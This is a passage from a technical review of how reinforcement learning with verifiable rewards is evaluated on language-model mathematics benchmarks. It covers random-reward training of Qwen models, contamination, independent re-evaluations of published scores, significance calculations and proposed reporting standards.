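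Shao and colleagues also strengthened the habit directly by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". This raised the share of answers with Python above 99% within 20 steps and improved the score. When answers with Python could not earn rewards, format rewards stopped helping, but rewards for incorrect answers still improved scores on MATH-500. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B write little or no code, so they had no such habit to strengthen. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B writes code in 98% of its answers, but does better without code.

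The evidence about clipping itself is less clear. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways and found that, averaged over several seeds, only the runs with clipping improved. However, two of these ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, and some runs using the third still reached high scores. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but gave clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

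### Whether clipping is too weak

Between those two versions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it sometimes declined. The model's output became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but scores could rise in either case. This is hard to explain if the gain comes from strengthening confident choices.

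They also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The bias can't be ruled out just because it is small relative to a single update. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has no preferred direction, so much of it cancels over many updates, while a consistent bias accumulates. The sum of n random steps grows only as √n, so a bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates. The actual bias may be much smaller or less consistent than this calculation assumes.

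The training runs are better evidence. Both groups saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B improve without clipping, so the gain doesn't require clipping, although clipping may contribute in some setups.

### A score the untrained model could already reach

The chat template offers a simpler explanation for these gains. Wu and colleagues, whose probe found memorized contest problems in Qwen models, reproduced the gains from random rewards and then tested the untrained model with greedy decoding. It scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its chat template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' random-reward model finished at 70.8%, so 300 steps of training helped about as much as removing the template. Training with true rewards reached 78.5%, about 6 points above the best untrained score.

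Learning to box the answer explains part of the gain from random rewards. Under Qwen's default prompt, the parser could read an answer in 78.9% of the responses. If it could have read the rest, and they had been right as often, the score would have been 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. That is close to the 13.8 points gained from format rewards, but it leaves about 8 points of the random-reward gain unexplained.

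The share of readable answers doesn't fully explain the differences between prompts either. The meaningless filler text beat Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt even though it produced fewer readable responses, 84.1% against 93.1%. The default prompt seems to suppress something besides boxed answers, perhaps the habit of writing code.

The template may also explain the small gains on AIME 2025. The table gives Wu and colleagues' scores for the untrained model, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

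| Test set | With template | Without template | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8 | 68.5 | 19.7 | 40% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 60% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 94% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 65% |

Removing the template adds many more points on the two older sets than on the two newer ones, whose problems the model can't have memorized, but relative to the starting score, the gain on the newer sets is at least as large. A training method that only undid the harm from the template would therefore show a large gain on MATH-500 and a small one on AIME 2025, even without contamination. The small gain on AIME 2025 may reflect how few of its problems the model can solve.

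### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues instead favor the explanation that random rewards help the model recall leaked answers. When the untrained model is given only the first 40% of each AIME 2024 problem, the template cuts its score from 14.2% to 1.3%, so training that undoes the template's effect could also restore recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

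To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then joins them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each problem has 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation.

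A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, which the model almost never gets exactly right. An ordinary reward of 1 or 0 would rarely pay out, so the true reward gives partial credit for being close. For an answer a and a correct value b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

When right answers were rewarded, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, because if random rewards had drawn on real mathematical ability, the model should also have improved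 on uncontaminated problems.

That conclusion goes too far, because freedom from contamination is not the only difference between generated arithmetic and contest problems. A contest problem requires choosing a method, and Qwen's habit of writing Python may help by organizing the solution. A RandomCalculation problem already states every operation, so the difficulty is in calculating precisely. Code that is never run helps less with that, so random rewards could produce little gain on these problems even if they improve contest scores by reinforcing habits.

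The experiment changed the training problems as well as the test. Shao and colleagues trained on ordinary mathematics problems, where random rewards might reinforce habits that carry over to new contests. The true reward varied continuously between 0 and 1, while the random reward was always 0 or 1, so shuffling the true rewards among the answers would have been a closer control.

As further evidence, Wu and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after random-reward training. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the 10-step problems. Memorized answers would produce such a difference, but so would the conventional wording of solutions to contest problems.

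### Gains on newly generated problems

A later experiment contradicts the claim that random rewards work only on leaked problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. The rewards did little for checkpoints from the main part of pretraining but could produce large gains in checkpoints from the next stage, which used a smaller, more selective mixture of data. Those later checkpoints may have learned from similar problems, but they can't have memorized the test problems.

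The results varied widely between seeds. In one experiment, a checkpoint that started at 13.5% reached 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The best run accounts for nearly all of that average, as the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. In another experiment with the same checkpoint, the average gain was 13.7 points and the best run reached 57.0%. A single random-reward run could therefore greatly overstate or understate the average gain.

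Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the researchers removed the instruction too, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the successful runs must have brought out an ability the model already had. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

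### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They report gains for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, but no comparable gains for the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Shao and colleagues, however, found that random rewards improved that model's MATH-500 score, though later in training than other rewards did.

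These results extend the effect to Llama but don't exclude the other explanations. QwQ comes from the Qwen team, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The Llama model's baseline also looks low. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% without clipping before training became unstable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model from the same series, scores 72 to 79% before any RL in other groups' tests. Chen and colleagues limited the Llama model's answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off many of them. Training could then have raised the score by making the answers shorter.

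Their mathematical argument concerns how far random rewards depart from true ones. If c of a group's G answers are right, true rewards give those answers a total of c(G − c)/G above the group average. Random rewards give them an expected total of zero, so the expected loss is the full c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The expected loss is therefore smaller for a strong model, and its training should fluctuate less.

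But the expected loss equals the entire true signal for every value of c, so random rewards give right answers no net reinforcement on average, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea by training two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average whichever model had written the answers, by 4.5 points against 0.6 in one case and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of accidentally rewarded wrong answers, so something about the model being trained must also affect the gains.

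### Random-reward runs as a control

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of reward errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) treat the cause of the gains from random rewards as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The proposed explanations are also compatible with each other. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain seems to come from recovering abilities that the default prompt had suppressed, including some recall of old problems. It remains unclear why training with random rewards recovers these abilities.

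The dispute matters for other RL methods because so much of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used at least one Qwen model. The review covers only work on reward errors, but reliance on Qwen is probably common in other RLVR research.

Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on other model families. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test problems, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Some of those failures may be due to poor tuning, since Shao's team kept most settings the same across models. Even on Qwen2.5-7B, their version of single-problem training reached only 54.8% on MATH-500, while they measured 71.2% for the original researchers' model.

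A random-reward run is a direct control for this problem. It should use the same starting model, training problems, prompt and number of updates as the real run, with only the rewards replaced. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, subtracting the random-reward gain reduces the gain attributable to rewarding correct answers from 29.1 points to 7.7. This estimate is approximate, because true rewards may bring out the same hidden abilities faster and then add something new.

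A comparison of two algorithms should include random-reward runs for each. If a new method beats GRPO by 3 points with both true and random rewards, its lead probably comes from how it changes the model's habits rather than from how well it learns from correct answers. This could realistically happen with variants that change the clipping limits, such as DAPO.

The random-reward control needs several seeds because Mao and colleagues' runs varied widely. One of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, three random-reward runs would add nearly 600 GPU-hours for each algorithm.

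Researchers should also repeat the comparison on a second model family before crediting a method. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ don't count as a second family for a method developed on Qwen, because they share its pretraining. OLMo2-7B would be a better choice, because in Shao and colleagues' experiments it improved substantially only with true rewards.

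## Which reported gains survive re-evaluation

A random-reward control requires new training runs, but anyone can download a published model and test it again. Two groups each retested dozens of models under one set of conditions. Some well-known gains disappeared, while other published scores were matched or exceeded.

### Two large re-evaluations

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model with the same software on the same type of rented GPU. They used ten evaluation seeds for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three for MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They limited answers to 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. They chose the best decoding settings for each model separately, because shared settings could have favored some models over others.

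The table gives the gains of some RL-trained models over their starting models, in percentage points. The figure after each ± is the standard error from prediction noise, calculated from the published standard deviations over ten runs.

| Starting model | RL-trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.6 |
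| | II-Thought | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| | STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| | FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| | DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Light-R1 | 0.7 ± 2.5 | 2.0 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 0.1 ± 1.5 |
| | LIMR | 10.0 ± 1.6 | −0.9 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 10.7 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |
| | Open Reasoner Zero | 16.4 ± 1.4 | 15.7 ± 0.9 |

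Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL rarely improves the distilled models, with DeepScaleR as the only robust exception. They also conclude that RL-trained models tend to overfit AIME 2024.

Tu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem from each model, using one family of prompts and the same checker throughout. They compared the results with the developers' published scores. The last two columns below show the trained model's score minus the starting model's, both as measured by Tu and colleagues.

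| Model | Published, AIME 2024 | Re-measured, AIME 2024 | Re-measured gain, AIME 2024 | Re-measured gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 46.7 | 30.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 39.3 | 31.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 43.1 | 38.5 | +7.4 | +6.5 |
| ProRL, first version (1.5B) | 48.1 | 45.6 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | +13.2 | +12.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | +9.5 | +17.7 |
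| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | +35.9 | +27.8 |

The two groups agree closely about Open-RS3, which has the most inflated score in the table. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, while Hochlehnert's group measured 29.7% and Tu's group 30.9%, about what each group measured for the starting model. If the published figure came from a single run, in which the model solved 14 of the 30 problems, that run was more than three standard deviations above the model's average, which happens by chance less than once in a thousand runs. Picking the best of several checkpoints makes such a score more likely, but the original test conditions probably differed as well.

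The groups agree less about STILL-3. One measured a gain of 6.0 points and the other measured 0.3. Prediction noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so decoding settings may have contributed. Both groups still scored the model well below the published 39.3%.

Several other scores held up. AceReason-Nemotron-14B came within 1.4 points of its published score on both AIME contests, and DAPO-Qwen-32B did slightly better than its developers reported. In six of the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues made across six test sets, the re-measured score was higher than the published one. In the four largest discrepancies on AIME 2024, however, the published score was higher.

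### Inflated scores and inflated gains

A published score can be too high without exaggerating the benefit of training. If a lenient checker adds five points to the scores of both the starting model and the trained one, the gain stays the same. But if the starting score is too low, the gain is exaggerated even when the final score is accurate, as in many of the papers that Chandak and colleagues audited.

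DeepScaleR's reported score of 43.1% on AIME 2024 was probably 3 to 6 points too high, but most of its gain seems real. Hochlehnert's group measured 37.0%, up from 28.7% for the starting model; Tu's group measured 38.5%, up from 31.2%; and He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, measured 40.2%, up from 29.9%. These are gains of 8.3, 7.4 and 10.3 points. On AIME 2025, the three groups' results imply gains of 6 to 8 points.

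This agreement confirms the measurement of one trained model on one set of problems. Nobody retrained DeepScaleR for these re-evaluations, so they can't show how well a second run of the same recipe would do.

Test conditions can also change the measured gain. On Minerva Math, the second version of ProRL scores 49.0% in the JustRL experiments and 39.8% in Tu and colleagues' tests. The starting model's scores differ much less, at 34.7% and 32.2%, so the gain is 14.4 points in the first setup and 7.6 in the second. The JustRL experiments used an additional model to find correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed. Perhaps ProRL writes more such answers than its starting model does. Using the same checker for both models makes the comparison consistent, but the gain can still depend on the choice of checker.

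### Gains within the spread of single runs

The best-known chart in Hochlehnert and colleagues' paper shows several RL-trained models scoring within the range of repeated runs of their starting model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the methods do not significantly outperform the starting model. This reasoning is faulty because it compares averages with the spread of single runs.

Single runs of the starting model on AIME 2024 have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and those of DeepScaleR 6.6. The standard error of the difference between the two ten-run averages is

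√(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10) = 2.6 points

DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is 3.2 standard errors, and FastCuRL's gain is 3.7. Both gains lie within the range of single runs, but ten runs per model are enough to distinguish these models from their starting model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

Whether the gain extends to other problems also depends on data noise. If the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9, data noise adds about 2.4 points of error, and DeepScaleR's gain falls to 2.4 standard errors. Averaging its gains over both AIME contests raises the figure to about 3.5 standard errors. Even with a correlation of 0.7, the average gain is 2.4 standard errors, so DeepScaleR is very probably better than its starting model at AIME problems in general.

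A non-significant result is also weak evidence that a gain is zero. For Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten runs give a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to +5 points, which includes gains as large as many papers report. Tu and colleagues' larger test sets give better evidence. Across all six, the three Open-RS models average about 49.0% and their starting model 49.5%, so any general improvement must be small.

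### Gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues inferred overfitting partly from the large drop in RL-trained models' scores between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. But the starting models' scores drop too, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, falling from 28.7% to 22.3%. Comparing each RL-trained model's gain over its starting model in the two years removes this shared drop.

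The gains follow no single pattern. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, while Open Reasoner Zero gained 16.4 and 15.7. Oat-Zero-7B, by contrast, gained 7.3 and 0.1, and LIMR gained 10.0 and lost 0.9. (A separate table by Hochlehnert and colleagues lists DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2025 as only 4.4 points. The other two groups' results are closer to 8.0.)

A method that improves a model may not add the same number of points on every contest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model for Oat-Zero-7B and LIMR, solves 20.7% of AIME 2024 but only 8.7% of AIME 2025. When a model almost never solves most of the problems, a moderate improvement may hardly change its score (a floor effect).

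One way to allow for it is to assume that training multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in both years. LIMR's rise from 20.7% to 30.7% multiplies the odds by 1.7. Applying that factor to the starting score of 8.7% on AIME 2025 gives 13.9%, a gain of 5.2 points instead of 10.0. The expected gain for Oat-Zero-7B is 3.7 points. Both models fell short of these lower expectations, LIMR by about six points and Oat-Zero-7B by nearly four.

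Data noise could explain some of the shortfall. In the evenly spread example with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two years' gains has a standard error of about 3.3 points from data noise. FastCuRL's and STILL-3's smaller gains on AIME 2025 are therefore weak evidence of overfitting. LIMR's difference of 10.9 points is harder to attribute to chance.

Contamination seems a better explanation than overfitting during RL for the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model shows signs of having memorized some AIME 2024 problems, so RL could have raised the 2024 scores by improving recall of those problems. The two results also aren't independent, since both gains are measured from the same starting scores.

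Tu and colleagues found the same pattern for Oat-Zero-7B, which gained about 11 points on one contest and 0.1 on the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the trained and starting models seem to have been scored differently. The trained model's scores correspond to exactly 8 and 2 correct answers out of 30, which suggests greedy decoding, while the starting model's scores are averages over sampled answers.

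Results from later models make a general claim of overfitting less plausible. In Tu and colleagues' tests, Polaris-7B gained 13.2 points on AIME 2024 and 12.6 on AIME 2025. Skywork-OR1-7B, another RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters, gained 13.7 and 12.2. Developers trained both models after AIME 2025 took place, so its problems may not have been entirely new to the models.

ProRL is a less favorable case. From its first version to its second, its AIME 2024 score rose by 6.2 points while its AIME 2025 score fell by 0.9. The extra training may have improved something specific to the older contest, although data noise could explain much of the difference.

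### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked solutions, generalizes better than RL. Their strongest example is OpenThinker2, which scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025. Its reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 12.3% and 7.3%, so the gains were 40.7 and 33.7 points. Among the RL-trained models they tested, Open Reasoner Zero had the largest gain, 16.4 points on AIME 2024. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a much larger RL-trained model that Tu and colleagues tested, came closer to OpenThinker2's gains, with 35.9 and 27.8 points.

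This comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the fine-tuned models learned from solutions by stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the solutions for two of them, s1.1 and OpenThinker. RL only scores the model's own answers, while a solution from R1 shows every step of a method that the smaller model might never find by itself. OpenThinker2's score is also close to the 52.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's output. These results are good evidence that small models can learn a lot from a strong teacher, but they provide little evidence about which method is better without one.

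Distillation and RL can also work in sequence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 53.2% on AIME 2024 in Tu and colleagues' tests. Three developers trained it further with RL, and their models scored 65.8%, 66.5% and 66.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only one such RL-trained model at 7 billion parameters, Light-R1, which gained 0.7 points. Their pessimism about RL on distilled models fits most of the early-2025 models they tested, but not the three later models.

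Eurus-2 PRIME, which they put in the supervised group, probably belongs in the RL group, because the work they cite for it is titled *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. The model gained 5.5 points on AIME 2024 and 6.7 on AIME 2025, so moving it would slightly strengthen the case for RL.

Gains also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 falls from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten, while the gain of s1.1, a fine-tuned model, rises from 5.7 to 10.9 and then 13.5. They interpret their results as evidence against a loss of diversity, since pass@k seldom falls sharply. The DeepScaleR figures also fit Yue and colleagues' view that RL mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Results from a few models on one small contest aren't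 enough to settle that dispute, but a gain that almost disappears with five attempts is less useful to someone who can check several answers.

### Comparing algorithms rather than models

The re-evaluations provide good evidence that RL can improve a starting model, but almost no evidence that one RL algorithm is better than another. DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used GRPO-style training, yet DeepScaleR gained about 8 points and Open-RS3 about 1. Their developers used different training data and amounts of training, so neither result is much evidence for or against GRPO itself.

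JustRL is a useful test of how much the more elaborate recipes contribute. It left out almost all the techniques that developers of small models had added to GRPO, such as raising the length limit in stages, penalizing long answers and filtering problems during training. It kept the settings fixed throughout training, sampled eight answers per problem and used DAPO's training set of about 17,000 problems. Its one addition was DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, so the recipe is not quite plain GRPO.

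They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 32 GPUs for about 15 days. The table gives the estimated training budgets and the average scores over nine mathematics test sets.

| Starting model | Starting score | Elaborate recipe | JustRL | Tokens, elaborate recipe | Tokens, JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7 | 53.1 (ProRL, second version) | 54.9 | 280 billion | 140 billion |
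| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 63.8 (QuestA) | 64.3 | 260 billion | 110 billion |

JustRL's leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points over its rivals are too small to show that its simpler recipe is better, especially with one trained model per recipe. The results do show that a simple recipe can reach about the same level. That conclusion is safer because it rests on JustRL's larger gains of 17.2 and 7.6 points over the starting models.

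The claim that JustRL needs half the compute depends on He and colleagues' assumption that ProRL and QuestA discard half of their generated answers. Both methods discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Without that assumption, the ProRL budget falls to about 140 billion tokens and the QuestA budget to about 130 billion. The estimates also assume that every answer reached the length limit, although JustRL's answers averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the run. ProRL also spent part of its training on puzzles outside mathematics, which the nine test sets don't measure.

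JustRL trains on DAPO's training set, which overlaps with past AIME problems, so its AIME scores call for some caution. Its lead over ProRL doesn't depend on those scores, since it also leads by an average of 2.6 points on three university-run contests from 2025 (HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC).

He and colleagues also trained two variants of their recipe on the DeepSeek model. The original recipe reached about 55% on AIME 2024. Adding DAPO's penalty for overlong answers made the score level off at about 50%, and adding both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker made it level off at about 45%. The output of both variants became much less varied during training. The ten-point drop is fairly convincing, but the five-point drop is smaller than the 5.9 points needed for significance in the earlier worked example, and that threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs. He and colleagues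 acknowledge that they can't isolate which parts of their recipe matter.

### Techniques tested one at a time

In *Part I* (subtitled "Tricks or Traps?"), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several parts of GRPO and DAPO by changing one technique at a time and keeping everything else fixed. They used one training program for four models, the base and fully trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They built easy, medium and hard training sets of 5,000 problems each, and tested the trained models on six mathematics sets.

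They found that the better choice often depended on the starting model or the training data:

- Giving every token equal weight, as DAPO does, helped the 8-billion-parameter base model. GRPO's equal weight for every answer usually worked better on the fully trained version.
- Raising the upper clipping limit helped the fully trained models but did little for the base models or made them worse.
- Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems. On hard problems, it made little difference.
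- Excluding answers that hit the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less at 20,000.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves, which is consistent with the result for this step. That result could explain why GRPO looks better in some experiments and Dr. GRPO in others.

Liu and colleagues also combined two techniques, equal weight per token and division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, in a method called Lite PPO. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO on average in their experiments with base models.

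Their evidence consists mostly of smoothed training curves, whose shaded bands show fluctuations during training, not differences between repeated runs. RL improved the fully trained models by only about two points, which leaves little room to rank techniques on them. Claims that a technique helps one kind of model but not another need even more data than ordinary comparisons, because they depend on the gap between two differences. If each difference has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points.

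*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) compares the three algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model was trained on Countdown, a game where it combines given numbers to reach a target. The tests used other tasks, so the comparison measures how well the training transfers. The table gives the starting model's percentage score on each test and the gain from each algorithm in percentage points.

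| Test | Starting score | Gain with PPO | Gain with GRPO | Gain with DAPO, without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +4.9 |
| MATH | 23.3 | +1.8 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| BBH | 35.3 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +4.2 |

GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while BBH and MMLU-Pro cover reasoning and knowledge in many subjects. DAPO came first or tied for first on all four tests, but only without dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. In Lian's experiments, dynamic sampling made each step take about 25% longer and didn't improve accuracy.

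GSM8K and MMLU-Pro are much larger than AIME. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so by Wang's rule the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points. DAPO leads GRPO by 2.5 points on GSM8K, or 1.8 standard errors. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and DAPO's lead of 1.8 points is more than four standard errors, so the trained models do differ on that benchmark.

The MMLU-Pro lead still doesn't establish a difference between the algorithms, because Lian reports one score per method and no variation between training runs. If separate runs vary by 0.7 points, as in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the lead falls to about 1.7 standard errors. Repeating the training runs a few times would help more than adding test questions.

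### Rankings that change with compute

Even a well-controlled comparison may apply only to the amount of training it used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) addresses this by fitting a curve to each method's performance as compute increases. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the curve as

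r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used and r₀ is the performance before training. A is the ceiling that performance approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises around that point.

Suppose two methods start from 30% and both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

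| GPU-hours | Faster method | Method with the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 10,000 | 48.2% | 51.4% |

A paper that stopped training at 1,000 GPU-hours would put the faster method four points ahead, while one that continued to 10,000 would put it three points behind, and both could be correct. The survey notes that longer answers and larger batches can create this trade-off by slowing progress at first but raising the ceiling later.

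The researchers used their results to design ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques. They extrapolated its training curve from early data, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the prediction. ScaleRL also scaled better than other common recipes in their comparison. The success of the combination doesn't show how the individual techniques rank.

Model choice mattered more than any other factor that was scaled. According to the survey, a much larger model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using one sixth of the RL compute.

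Extrapolation works only if the early run is long enough. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

r(C) ≈ r₀ + (A − r₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

Over a short run, a method with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can produce the same curve as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. Short runs on small models may therefore show which method learns faster at first but not which would eventually do better.

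"Equal compute" can also be measured in several ways. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews self-distillation, an alternative to GRPO in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. In the original experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation sampled one of up to 1,024. That is far less sampling, but in a timing test with Qwen3-8B at a matched budget, a self-distillation training step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO. Self-distillation's advantage was that it needed fewer steps.

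The choice of stopping point also affects the ranking. The self-distilled 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training. That 2.8-point difference is larger than many reported gaps between GRPO variants.

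## Reporting standards and better test sets

Researchers can fix the stopping point before they see any scores, which keeps it from influencing the ranking. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), a study of self-distillation, saves a checkpoint every 10 steps but reports only the last one, at step 50, for every method. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) instead publishes AIME scores for eight checkpoints per training run, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the choice of checkpoint. Both practices require few extra resources, though some other proposed standards require more.

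### The proposals compared

Hochlehnert and colleagues focus on making scores repeatable, while Tu and colleagues focus on comparing a trained model fairly with its baseline. Miller and Wang cover the statistics of the difference between two models.

| Recommendation | Proposed by | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten evaluation seeds on small tests | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reporting one lucky run | 300 answers per model for one AIME contest |
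| Public code, prompts and outputs | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Hidden settings and undetected mistakes | Storage and some preparation |
| Robust answer parsing | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Mistaking better formatting for better mathematics | Programming and manual checks |
| Equal sampling budgets | Tu and colleagues | Mistaking extra attempts for a better model | More answers from the baseline |
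| Accuracy plotted against k | Tu and colleagues | A conclusion that holds at only one k | Enough answers for the largest k |
| At least three seeds | Tu and colleagues | Relying on one random draw | Low for evaluations, high for training runs |
| A contamination screen and one clean test set | Tu and colleagues | Rewarding memorized answers | Short probes, and fewer usable problems |
| Paired differences from per-problem results | Miller, Wang | Missing a gain because problems vary in difficulty | Almost nothing |
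| Power stated in advance | Miller | Running a test that is too small | A short calculation, and often a larger test |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend ten evaluation seeds. With one answer per problem, this is equivalent to avg@10, so a paper that reports avg@32 already exceeds the recommendation. They also ask for the standard deviation across seeds, which measures the variation of a single run rather than of the average and leaves out data noise.

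Tu and colleagues don't specify whether their three seeds are for evaluation or training. Training a model three times would fill the biggest gap in the table, since no other item covers variation between training runs, but three more evaluations of one model would add little to avg@32. None of the proposals requires researchers to disclose how many variants they tried.

Limited computing time is a better reason for training only once than for testing on only one contest. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), a GRPO run took 120 to 144 hours, and evaluating one model with 16 answers to each of 30 problems took about eight hours. The paper cites this computing time as its reason for using one training seed. A second GRPO run would have taken as long as 15 to 18 more evaluations of that size.

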